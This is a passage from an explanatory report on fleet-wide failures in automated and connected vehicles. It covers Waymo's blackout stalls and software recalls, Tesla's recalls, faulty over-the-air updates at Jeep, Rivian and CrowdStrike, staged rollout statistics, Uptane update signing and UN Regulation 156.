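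City supervisors questioned Waymo at a hearing on 2 March 2026. Sam Cooper, who manages the company's incident response programme, took full responsibility for "the communication gaps that occurred that evening", but could not say how many extra staff Waymo had hired for surges. The fire and emergency departments wanted Waymo's software to take in their "avoid the area" notices, but Cooper would not commit to this. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how the city could rely on assistants in the Philippines in an emergency. Waymo's Chinmay Jain replied that their location had made no difference. The length of the queue supports his answer, since a quarter-second delay on the line adds little to a ten-minute wait. Supervisor Myrna Melgar told KQED the next day that Waymo's support was "adequate for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster.

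### The case for waiting

Nusca (2025), in *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout*, describes an online debate over whether the cars were wrong to be cautious. Human drivers behave unpredictably when traffic lights fail, and a robotaxi that misjudges a dark junction could kill somebody, while waiting mostly delays people. Waymo says it set up the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" when it had few cars on the road. It blames the gridlock mainly on the outage and the number of dark signals, which is plausible, since the city's rail services also had to cut back that evening.

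This is a good defence of a car that waits at the stop line, but a much weaker one of the cars that stopped in the middle of a junction, where Fortune reports that other drivers had to swerve around them. The waiting also affected people who had no say in it, such as the patient whose ambulance was 40 minutes late. Waymo concedes part of the point, saying that the requests worked in smaller outages and that it is now adapting them to its current scale.

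Koopman told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars started having trouble, which would not have required the cars to take more risks. By Waymo's timeline, the suspension came 55 minutes after the surge. In the invented fleet above, the queue would have nearly reached its ceiling of 450 cars by then. If Waymo had suspended the service earlier, many cars could have parked before the backlog formed, although the streets would still have taken time to clear because the cars had to get past dark junctions to reach a depot.

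### Waymo's changes and California's rules

Waymo's main remedy was a fleet-wide update that gives the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they cross dark junctions more decisively and send fewer requests. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, and a sudden rise in requests about dead signals triggers an internal alert. Cutting requests is probably better value than hiring. In the invented fleet, an update that reduced the blackout rate from four requests an hour to one would cut the assistants' load from full capacity to 50%. Hiring enough people to answer four an hour would mean at least doubling the staff, who would sit idle on most days. With fewer requests, however, staff check fewer crossings. Waymo also promised closer emergency planning with the city and more training for first responders.

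The update deals with dark signals, but other events can also strand a fleet. When more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks on 4 July 2026, Waymo's cars again added to the gridlock. Some ran out of battery and needed tow trucks, which were stuck behind stalled robotaxis, according to Mission Local's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026). Lurie wrote to the state that the manual overrides meant for police and firefighters had reportedly not worked as designed.

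California had tightened its rules by then, though it started well before the blackout. The main provisions come from a 2024 law, AB 1777, and from regulations that the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted on 28 April 2026. Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. Remote assistants must have training and a driving licence, which may be foreign, and must be able to immobilise a car. Emergency officials can also declare an area off limits. The company must then direct its cars to leave within two minutes, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

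That last duty would help an ambulance only if the cars could follow the direction they were given. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes it as a duty to "issue direction" to the fleet, but a car waiting for an assistant at a dark junction might stay where it is. The 30-second limit covers calls from officials. Neither the DMV's announcement nor the Assembly's paper mentions a limit on how long a car may wait for an answer, or a minimum number of assistants. Either requirement would bear more directly on what went wrong in December.

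The new reporting rules also have a gap. Companies must report each "vehicle immobilization" and state whether several of their cars stopped at the same time, but the definition covers only cars that somebody had to retrieve or drive away. More than 96% of the December stops would not qualify, because the cars eventually moved off by themselves. The Public Utilities Commission's category includes them, since it covers any stop of at least two minutes in which the car needs outside help. Waymo claims confidentiality for those figures in its quarterly reports. It initially did the same for the blackout figure, then released it voluntarily.

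### Permit conditions that grow with the fleet

In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman and Missy Cummings argue that operators should face additional permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size, to ensure that they can handle large-scale failures. Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, wants federal rules that guarantee backup remote operations in a catastrophe. Koopman wants companies that mishandled a blackout to prove that they could cope with an earthquake, which he fears could leave thousands of robotaxis blocking the road.

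The queue example supports tying such conditions to size. Suppose three companies have 90, 900 and 9,000 cars, each with one remote assistant for every 30 cars. In the same blackout, half of each fleet stalls. For the smallest company that means 45 cars, which police could work around, but for the largest it means 4,500 on the same streets. A rule that only fixed the number of cars per assistant would treat all three companies as equally safe.

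The threshold is harder to set. Waymo had more than 2,500 cars across five metropolitan areas at the time, and about a third of them drove through the blackout area that day, so the number of cars in one city probably matters more than the national total. A rule based on the number of assistants could also penalise a company whose cars rarely need help. A better rule would require a large operator to show, in a drill or simulation, that it can clear its cars from a blacked-out district within a set time.

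Waymo told the Public Utilities Commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's new rules to address, because the company had already identified the improvements it needed. It also opposed a fixed response time for passenger support, arguing that staffing needs change as fleets grow and cars handle more on their own. Those needs do change, but the commission could revise a standard as the technology improves, and the July gridlock makes it harder to justify leaving the matter to the company.

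Others want outright limits. An Uber and Lyft driver quoted in Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) proposed capping self-driving cars at 5% of California's ride-hailing vehicles, and some residents want Waymo off the streets during big events. In ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), Smith said a ban during events could work as a stopgap but not permanently, because hospital staff and night cleaners still have to get to and from work.

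The DMV can now order a company to reduce its fleet in a given area. Before April it could only suspend or revoke a permit, so when Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews in August 2023, the DMV had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut. The new power lets the DMV respond to a failure, whereas Koopman and Cummings want a test before the fleet grows. In a July 2026 letter, Lurie moved towards their position by asking for proof that robotaxis can handle large-scale incidents. Later that month, Representative Kevin Mullin announced a federal bill, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, that would require companies to communicate better with first responders, according to The Voice's *San Francisco officials back robotaxi federal bill following Waymo incidents* (2026).

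## Waymo's and Tesla's software recalls: the same defect in every car

In Wuhan, and separately in San Francisco, many robotaxis stopped within a few hours. A hidden defect shared by a whole fleet usually appears more gradually, as one car after another encounters the situation that triggers it. In the United States, recalls are the main public record of such defects. Waymo filed at least five between December 2025 and November 2026, each covering thousands of cars, and in some cases the first remedy did not fix the problem.

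### How a software recall works

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees US vehicle recalls. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect sends the agency a report describing the defect, how many vehicles may have it, the danger it poses, how the company found it and the planned remedy. The company can file before it has a remedy, but it must later describe the remedy in an amended report. NHTSA reminded Waymo of this duty after the company filed a recall over flooded roads while it had only temporary measures in place.

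Waymo installs its fixes over the air, and because it owns its cars, it has no other owners to notify. It sometimes finishes a repair before the recall begins. For a defect involving school buses, Waymo had updated every car by 17 November 2025 and decided to conduct a recall on 2 December, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

Each report also estimates the percentage of listed vehicles with the defect. The figure can be small for a badly made part, because most of the parts may be sound. Waymo's reports put it at 100%, because all the listed cars run the faulty software.

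NHTSA can investigate before or after a recall. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that it opened a preliminary evaluation of Waymo's behaviour around school buses on 17 October 2025. If incidents continue after a remedy, the agency can open a recall query into whether the remedy was adequate. A query can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the remedy failed, as the blog Bot Mutiny explains in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

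### Closed freeway lanes, April to November 2026

Waymo began offering freeway rides to some passengers in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles on 12 November 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one car in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a construction zone on 11 April 2026, and five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it learned of closures and responded to them.

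On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into active roadworks. Waymo said the software may not have recognised the construction zone, or may have given too much weight to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. The company restricted freeway driving again, decided on 8 June to issue a recall, and sent out new software between 16 and 29 June. The update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them priority over other freeway hazards and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also let its remote assistants do more to help a car that had entered a zone. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June.

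The entries started again in the autumn. Waymo's next recall report, 26E086, lists eight between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 6 November Waymo released an update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", in the report's words, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). The wording suggests that the update was meant more to keep cars away from closures than to improve how they drove around them. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones, bringing the total to 11.

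California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, a day short of a year after the first freeway rides, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The DMV pointed to three cars that had entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame and another that tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates the Burlingame entries to 5 November, so they were probably among the first eight.

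Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all its markets, although the order applied only in California, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the state restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and one over junctions where a person directs traffic. The second followed a collision. A Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had completed an update for that defect on 6 November. As of 30 November, it was still working on a final remedy for the closed-lane defect and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

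The November recalls cover 4,488 cars, which appears to be Waymo's whole driverless fleet. The June recall covered 3,871, as NHTSA's letter acknowledging it confirms. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a press report that mistakenly gave the June figure for the November recalls. The June recall included only cars with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system that could drive on freeways without a person on board. The November recalls also include sixth-generation cars, and the fleet had grown since June.

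Waymo had tried three remedies by then: the April measures, the June software and the November update. Its cars entered closures after each one. This doesn't prove that the same defect survived all three, because missing a sign on a ramp and driving between cones may have different causes in the software, but the danger to a road worker behind the cones is much the same either way.

When a mistake is rare, a short period without one is also weak evidence that a remedy has worked. Suppose a car wrongly enters one in every 1,000 closures it meets. Even if an update changes nothing, the fleet has a 37% chance of passing the next 1,000 closures without a mistake. That chance falls to 5% after about 3,000 closures, or more if a single badly marked closure tends to fool several cars. The three months between the June remedy and the first entry listed in the autumn were therefore weaker evidence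 that the remedy had worked than they must have seemed.

### School buses and flooded roads

The school bus defect began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of Waymo's fleet in mid-September and changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. Because of the change, the software could wrongly treat a car waiting behind a stopped school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on while the red lights were still flashing. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed the bus.

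Waymo's engineers noticed a rise in such events in October and identified the cause. The company began sending out a fix on 5 November, outside its normal release schedule, and the last car received it on 17 November. The recall report covers 3,067 vehicles and lists 12 police citations but no collisions.

Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of these may have involved cars still waiting for the update. Waymo said it believed its cars were now better than human drivers in these situations.

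On 6 November 2026, nearly a year after the update, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the update was complete. Austin's schools had documented 19 violations in all, and Atlanta's had documented six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

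The update may have helped even though most of the incidents came after it. The defect had been visible for only eight weeks when the last car got the new software, and the query opened about 50 weeks after that. If NHTSA had counted incidents over that whole period and 60% of them came after the update, the weekly rate would have fallen by about three-quarters. But NHTSA keeps the total confidential and has not yet established what caused the later incidents. Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March, which is encouraging, although schools were closed for part of that time and a citation requires somebody to record the violation.

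The flooded-road recall began on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, but still drove into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles that could have done the same. That day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep the whole fleet off faster roads at times and places where flooding was likely. This made the cars less likely to encounter a flood but did not fix the defect. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May.

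| Waymo recall | Cars | Reported incidents | Result of the first remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations, no collisions | More incidents followed; NHTSA is reviewing the remedy |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | 1, with nobody in the car | Temporary limits on driving; final remedy pending in May |
| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | 13 entries in April and May | Cars entered closures again from October |
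| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 entries, no collisions | Three of the 11 entries came after the update of 6 November |
| Manual traffic control, November 2026 | 4,488 | 1 collision | Update complete on 6 November; too recent to judge |

The vehicle counts also roughly track Waymo's growth. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 1,212 cars, all of which had run software from before November 2024. A defect in Waymo's software now affects nearly four times as many cars, but the recalls don't all cover the same kinds of car, so the counts are not a proper census.

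### Tesla and the human driver

Tesla's two large recalls in 2023 covered far more cars than Waymo has, and those cars had a human driver who was supposed to watch the road. The first concerned Full Self-Driving Beta, which steers, brakes and accelerates under the driver's supervision. Among other things, it could drive straight through a junction from a turn-only lane. The second concerned Autopilot, a simpler driving aid whose checks did not do enough to keep drivers attentive.

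An attentive driver can correct an error caused by a shared defect before it does harm. Different drivers are also unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment, so they give a fleet some of the variety that identical software lacks. The Autopilot recall concerned driver attention. If the system makes it easy to stop paying attention, supervision weakens in every car that has it, and a software error that drivers would normally catch is more likely to end in a crash.

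Tesla's remedy for Autopilot was an update that added more warnings and checks on the driver. In 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query into whether this was enough, after crashes in cars that had received the update. The agency was also concerned that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it. Waymo owns its cars and can update all of them without anyone opting in, but they have no driver to step in when a remedy fails.

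### When one defect catches many cars

The school bus defect was in about 3,000 cars that drove in cities every school day, but it led to only 12 citations in seven weeks. It appeared only when a car came upon a stopped school bus and misjudged whether it was in the way, which happened to different cars on different days. People can easily mistake such a defect for a series of unrelated errors.

The freeway entries were much more clustered in time. Of the 13 that Waymo described in its June recall, 12 happened on two days. If 13 entries had fallen at random over the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, the chance of seven landing on the same day would be well below one in 100,000. Waymo mentions other events that it does not describe, so the true count is higher, but a few more would not change the conclusion. The most likely explanation is that one car after another drove into the same roadworks.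 A closure stays in place for hours, so many more cars can encounter it than a school bus that soon drives away.

The number of cars caught by such a trigger depends on how often they arrive and how quickly the operator reacts. If a robotaxi reaches a confusing closure every ten minutes, and the operator needs an hour to notice the problem and reroute the rest, six cars will enter. If five times as many robotaxis use the road, 30 will enter in the same hour. Claims Journal carried reports in October 2026 that Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet to 20,000. Many of those cars would go to new cities, so traffic past any one closure would probably grow less than fivefold, but Waymo will still need to react faster to keep the number of cars caught at each closure from rising.

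Even so, a closure affects only the cars on that road, whereas a storm could affect cars across a whole city. The flood defect is therefore more worrying than its single incident suggests, and Waymo's interim limits were a sensible response because they applied before the next storm and did not depend on each car assessing the water correctly.

### One report can repair the whole fleet

Shared software also has a large advantage, because one correction can improve every car. Fining a human driver for passing a stopped school bus doesn't make anyone else drive better. NHTSA opened its school bus investigation after a media report about one car, according to its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Waymo's engineers were examining the same problem that month, and every affected car had a correction 18 days after the company decided to send one out. The flood restrictions took less than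 a day.

This advantage is smaller when the fix is incomplete, because every car receives the same incomplete fix and the operator may relax restrictions that had been keeping people safe. Waymo let its cars back onto freeways in June, relying on software that did not prevent the autumn entries. A longer trial with a few cars might have revealed the weakness, but the mistake is rare enough that the trial might have missed it.

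Being able to restrict the fleet may therefore be more valuable than being able to repair it. Waymo needed weeks to write and install software for construction zones, but it could keep cars off freeways in the meantime, and the restriction worked even though nobody fully understood the defect. Passengers lost a faster route, a minor inconvenience compared with the danger to road workers.

### What crash rates can show

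Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure Rivers mentions alongside the November recalls. This is substantial evidence about ordinary driving. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a driver, so the comparison doesn't depend on a short run of good luck, and it already includes the crashes of cars with these defects. A person choosing between a Waymo and a human taxi driver for one trip should give this figure much more weight than any of the recalls.

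Crash rates are a weaker measure of mistakes that have not yet hurt anybody. Neither the 11 freeway entries nor the school bus violations in the December recall caused collisions, so they did not change the crash rate. Waymo pointed out that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. That probably reduced the danger, but the law requires drivers both to stop for the bus and to watch for children, and the cars were relying only on the second safeguard.

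Miles driven are a misleading measure of the risk of rare fleet-wide events. If a fault would affect every car at once, a year of safe driving counts as roughly one year of evidence about that fault, even with 4,488 cars on the road. As with the freeway closures, when an event has not happened in some number of years, one can be 95% confident only that its average rate is below three divided by that number. Five years without a fleet-wide crash would still be consistent with a rate as high as 0.6 a year, or one every 20 months. This calculation also assumes that the software stayed the same for all five years.

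A robotaxi fleet's crash record can overstate its safety when failures that affect many cars at once are rare. Suppose human drivers would have 100 serious crashes a year over the distance a fleet covers, and the fleet has five in an ordinary year. Suppose also that once in 20 years a shared fault makes 400 of its cars crash on the same evening. That adds an average of 20 crashes a year, for a long-run average of 25. In most years the published record would show a 95% reduction, and nobody could tell from it that the long-run reduction was 75%.

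The fleet in this example is still much safer than human drivers, so the risk of a rare disaster is not by itself a reason to prefer human driving. But 400 serious crashes in one evening would overwhelm a city's ambulances and hospitals, and some people would die who would have survived if the crashes had been spread over 20 years. An average crash rate leaves out these extra deaths.

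## Software updates that can disable vehicles: hybrid Jeeps in 2025 and Norway's bus test

Waymo got its school bus fix onto about 3,000 cars in 12 days because it can send software to all of them wirelessly. The update channel (the servers, signing keys and mobile links used to deliver software) can also spread a fault to a whole fleet. A maker may send a bad update by mistake or deliberately disable vehicles it has sold, and an intruder who takes over the channel may send a malicious update. Trying an update on a few vehicles first can catch a mistake, but it would not prevent a maker from disabling vehicles on purpose.

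### The Jeep update of October 2025

On Friday 10 October 2025, Jeep, a Stellantis brand, released an over-the-air update for its 4xe plug-in hybrids. Bell (2025), in *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs*, describes it as an infotainment update that owners installed by clicking on a pop-up message. Soon afterwards, Wrangler 4xe owners began reporting error messages and cars that suddenly lost power on the road or would not move at all.

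Stellantis's American subsidiary, FCA US, described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025). The update went to the telematics box, which connects the car to the backend. It could leave communication between the box and the hybrid control processor incomplete, and the processor could then reset while the car was moving, cutting drive power without warning. An update to a part that does not drive the car had thus cut propulsion. The recall report mentions no loss of steering or braking, so a driver could probably coast to the roadside, though that is dangerous from the fast lane of a busy motorway.

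FCA US used its update records to identify 24,238 Wranglers in the United States (model years 2023 to 2025) that had received the faulty software. Another 1,707 were in Canada, according to The Car Guide's *Jeep High Voltage Recall #2025571* (2025). By 14 October NHTSA had received more than 200 complaints, about one for every 120 of the American cars. FCA US had 111 customer assistance records and knew of no crashes or injuries.

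Jeep cancelled the update and sent out another on Saturday evening to restore the previous version. Owners did not have to approve this one, but Bell reports that the car had to be switched on for at least ten minutes in an area with good mobile coverage, so a car that had stalled in an underground garage would have had to wait. Some dealers did not know that the original update was the cause, and because it was released on a Friday, the first complaints arrived over a weekend.

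Restoring the old software solved the immediate problem, but Hurd (2025) points out in *Jeep Issues Emergency Recall for OTA-Bricked Wrangler 4xes* that it came too late for owners whose cars had already been towed. The rollback was safe because the update had not fixed anything critical. If the update had closed a serious security hole, Jeep would have had to choose between leaving cars at risk of losing power and leaving them open to hackers.

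FCA US opened a safety investigation on 14 October and decided on a recall two days later. Its *New Safety Recall Advanced Communication* (2025), dated 23 October, told dealers to stop selling the affected cars and said the final remedy was still in development.

The pop-up probably limited the damage, since owners who ignored it kept a working car. Jeep asked permission to install the new software but not to restore the old version. This makes sense, because a driver with a failing car may not see or trust a message. But a channel that can change software without the owner's consent is more useful to an intruder.

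### How fast a bad file can spread

Rivian, which makes electric pickups and SUVs, caught a similar mistake much sooner. On 13 November 2023 it released an update that disabled the infotainment system, then cancelled the update within two hours. By then 1,463 vehicles had installed it, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-783* (2023). This was a safety problem because drivers might be unable to use the windscreen defroster. Rivian released corrected software on 15 November, had repaired every vehicle by 19 November and knew of no crashes.

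Rivian sent out the wrong build, or finished version, of its software update. The file had the wrong security certificates and had not been tested. Rivian's software chief, Wassim Bensaid, blamed "a fat finger" in a post reproduced in Electrek's *Rivian software update bricks infotainment system, fix not obvious*. The correct build had been through several rounds of beta testing. More of that testing would not have helped, but sending the actual file to 50 customers first probably would have.

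Computers that are always online and accept files automatically can fail much faster than cars. Falcon, a program made by the security company CrowdStrike, watches business computers for attacks. CrowdStrike released a faulty data file to the Windows version at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. That averages about 109,000 devices a minute over the 78 minutes, compared with about 12 a minute for Rivian.

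Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not fix those that had crashed. Microsoft had to publish instructions for repairing them by hand, and the number of Falcon programs online did not return to its usual level until about 29 July. Jeep was luckier because its telematics boxes could still receive the old software. If an update had broken the boxes completely, every car would have needed repair at a workshop.

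The CrowdStrike fault was a hidden defect, shared across machines, that had been present for almost five months. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces it to a Falcon release in February 2024. One part of the program was designed to receive 21 pieces of information about an event, but another part supplied only 20. Nobody noticed the mismatch because the tests and the first data files accepted any value for the 21st item, so the program never tried to read it. Four such files worked normally in March and April. On 19 July a new file required a check of the 21st item, which made the program read past the end of its data and crash Windows. An automatic checker had approved the file because it was also designed for 21 items.

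CrowdStrike already released new versions of its program in stages, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. It did not stage the data files, which it sent out often to keep up with new attacks. It has since begun staging those too, and lets customers choose when and where to install them.

Vehicle fleets also receive urgent data other than program code. Waymo used map changes and weather controls to keep its cars off roads that might flood, and an error in such a restriction could strand cars across a city. Staging these changes over several days would be too slow to keep cars out of a flood, but trying a new restriction on 20 cars for ten minutes could reveal a mistake that immobilised them.

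### What a staged rollout can catch

The chance of catching a fault in a staged rollout depends on how often the fault appears and how much driving the first group does. Let p be the chance that an updated vehicle shows the fault on a given day. One vehicle then gets through one day without it with probability 1 − p. If n vehicles drive for d days, and each day's result is independent of the others, all of them get through with probability (1 − p)^(nd). The chance of seeing the fault at least once is therefore

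1 − (1 − p)^(nd).

If the fault appears on average once in 10,000 vehicle-days, a group of 4,000 vehicles has a 33% chance of showing it within one day and a 94% chance within seven.

| Vehicles in first group | After 1 day | After 7 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 7% | 26% |
| 400 | 4% | 24% | 70% |
| 4,000 | 33% | 94% | over 99.9% |

*Chance of seeing at least one failure when p = 1/10,000 per vehicle-day.*

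A carmaker with a million customers can easily find 4,000 cars for a first group, but for Waymo that would be nearly the entire driverless fleet. If Waymo started with 400 cars, it would need about 75 days for a 95% chance of seeing this fault. A fix for a dangerous defect can't wait that long, because the rest of the fleet would keep driving with the defect.

Common faults are much easier to catch. If each complaint to NHTSA about the Jeep update came from a different car, at least one car in 120 had trouble within four days. At that rate, a first group of 500 cars would have had a 98% chance of including at least one with trouble, and the other 23,700 or so could have kept their old software. The recall report does not mention whether Jeep staged the release. If it did, the stages were too large or too close together to stop the update before it reached more than 24,000 cars.

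The formula gives the chance that a fault occurs, which is higher than the chance that the maker recognises it. If owners or sensors report only one failure in ten, the 4,000 vehicles have a 24% chance of producing a report in a week, not 94%. When Jeep's update caused power losses, some dealers at first treated them as ordinary breakdowns. A maker is considerably more likely to recognise a fault if updated cars report resets and errors automatically and it compares them with cars still running the old version.

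Missing a rare fault is often tolerable if it affects vehicles independently. In a fleet of 4,000, it would appear about once every two and a half days, and the maker could investigate after the first few cases. A fault that lies dormant in every vehicle and then appears in all of them at once is more dangerous, and the formula greatly overstates the chance of catching it.

Suppose an update contains a security certificate that expires in a year, and the cars can't contact the backend without a valid one. The certificate remains valid throughout the trial, so the fault won't appear however many cars take part. If nobody renews the certificate, every car will lose its connection on the same day, months after the maker judged the update safe.

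Rare outside events cause a similar problem. Suppose a fault appears only during a citywide power cut, which happens on average once in five years. A one-week trial in that city has about a 0.4% chance of including a power cut, whether four cars take part or 4,000. Spreading the cars over ten cities with separate electricity grids raises the chance to only about 4%.

Engineers have to look for such faults deliberately, and they can test only for events that somebody has thought of. They can set a test car's clock forward, disconnect the car from the backend or switch off the traffic lights in a simulation. After the outage, CrowdStrike added fault injection, which means causing errors on purpose, to its tests.

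Keeping part of the fleet on older software is another safeguard. If a new fault affects the rest of the fleet at once, those vehicles may keep working. But the older version may contain the same fault, as CrowdStrike versions from February 2024 onward did, and it may lack recent security fixes.

### Signed updates and stolen keys

Vehicle makers use code signing to keep strangers from installing their own software. The maker runs the update through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint of the file, and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. Each vehicle holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. If anyone changes the file on its way to the car, its fingerprint no longer matches the signed one, and the car rejects the file.

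The simplest version is weak because anyone who steals the secret key can sign software that every vehicle will accept. Uptane, an open standard for vehicle updates, therefore divides signing authority among separate keys. *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2025) reports that many in the industry consider Uptane the de facto standard.

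Uptane uses two servers. The Image repository holds the software and signed descriptions that give each file's size and fingerprint. The Director repository selects which of those files a particular vehicle should install and signs the instructions. The vehicle's main update computer checks that the signed information from both servers matches before it installs anything.

The Director must respond to vehicles automatically, so most of its keys have to stay online, where anyone who breaks into the server can use them. People add software to the Image repository much less often, so they can keep its most important keys offline. Uptane's deployment guide says storing them on a USB stick in a safe deposit box would be enough.

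Each server also has four signing roles. Targets signs the file descriptions, Snapshot signs a list of the descriptions that belong together in the current release, and Timestamp confirms which list is the newest. Root distributes the public keys for all four roles and can cancel stolen ones. Because Root is so powerful, Uptane recommends requiring signatures from several administrators, for example at least five of eight.

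An intruder who controls only the Director can't make a fully protected computer run new malicious software, because the intruder can't sign for the Image repository. The intruder could still order cars to install genuine files that don't work together, which might be enough to disable them. Uptane recommends giving each file a release number so that cars can reject older, vulnerable versions. Signed information also expires, and some of the Director's lasts only about a day, so a car can tell when somebody is withholding new updates.

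Hagen and colleagues note that a modern car may contain more than 100 small computers. Uptane lets the less powerful ones check only part of the signed information, mainly the Director's, and rely on the main update computer for the rest. An attacker who compromised both the Director and the main computer could therefore do more harm than by compromising either alone.

Uptane explicitly does not cover malware inside a trusted package or break-ins at the systems that build the software. If an intruder changes the code before the maker signs it, the signature is genuine and every car accepts it. The standard suggests combining Uptane with tools that protect the build process. Uptane also does not check whether legitimate software works. If Jeep had signed its October update using Uptane, the cars would still have installed it and some would have lost power.

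Researchers have also found weaknesses within Uptane's intended scope. The survey *Secure OTA Software Updates in Connected Vehicles* (2019) cites two works that found Uptane vulnerable to attacks that return cars to older software. Hagen and colleagues report that a later automated analysis by Lorch and colleagues found all five previously known vulnerabilities and six new ones. The standards body acknowledged all six. Another team found that some attacks become possible when a carmaker leaves out defences such as the check on expiry dates.

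These findings are a reason to keep correcting Uptane rather than return to a single key. Hagen and colleagues, who work at Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo Cars, used a mathematical checking tool on another design, UniSUF, and found that it met requirements such as accepting only authentic software. Their proofs apply to a model in which the vehicle starts with a trusted root certificate, and a carmaker could still make a mistake when turning the design into code.

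Recovery from stolen keys can be slow. Uptane recommends updating vehicles by hand after a serious key theft, because the maker can't be sure it is still communicating with the right computers. A robotaxi company can do this as its cars return to the depot, but a carmaker would have to ask every affected owner to visit a dealer. Intruders have also reached cars through carmakers' customer and dealer systems, where they did not need to send an update.

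### What UN Regulation 156 requires

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) sets rules for vehicle software updates in countries that apply it. A manufacturer needs a certificate for its software update management system, the procedures it uses to prepare, record and deliver updates. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, describes approval as an audit in which the agency examines the manufacturer's system and interviews staff. In the European Union, the regulation has covered new vehicle types since July 2024. Since July 2026, it has also covered new complete vehicles whose manufacturers send updates that affect the vehicles' approved characteristics.

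For each update, the maker must record its purpose, which systems it may affect and whether it changes anything that regulators have approved. The maker must also confirm that the update is secure and has passed its tests. Users must be able to find out what an update will change, how long it will take, which functions will be unavailable and whether it succeeded. If installing an update while the vehicle is being driven would be unsafe, the maker must ensure that the vehicle cannot be driven until installation finishes.

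Zastrow (2021), of Stellantis, summarised the UN regulation's requirements for wireless updates a few weeks after it took effect. These include that the vehicle has enough power to complete the update and can restore the previous version if the update fails. But Jeep's update appears to have installed successfully and then caused a fault, which a rule about failed installations would not clearly cover. In any case, the United States does not apply the UN regulation.

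The record of which systems an update may affect is more directly relevant to the Jeep fault. A maker that compiles it carefully might discover that the telematics box can disrupt the hybrid processor, but another might wrongly record that the update affects only infotainment. The original regulation does not require a staged rollout or limit how many vehicles may receive an update at once, so a maker could follow the required procedures and still send a dormant fault to every car in one night.

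Amendments to the regulation became binding on 4 June 2026 for the countries that apply it (United Nations, 2026). In its proposal on the certificate wording, the United Kingdom notes that makers may have to change their management systems to meet the new requirements (listed in GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R156*, 2025).

### Ruter's test of two electric buses

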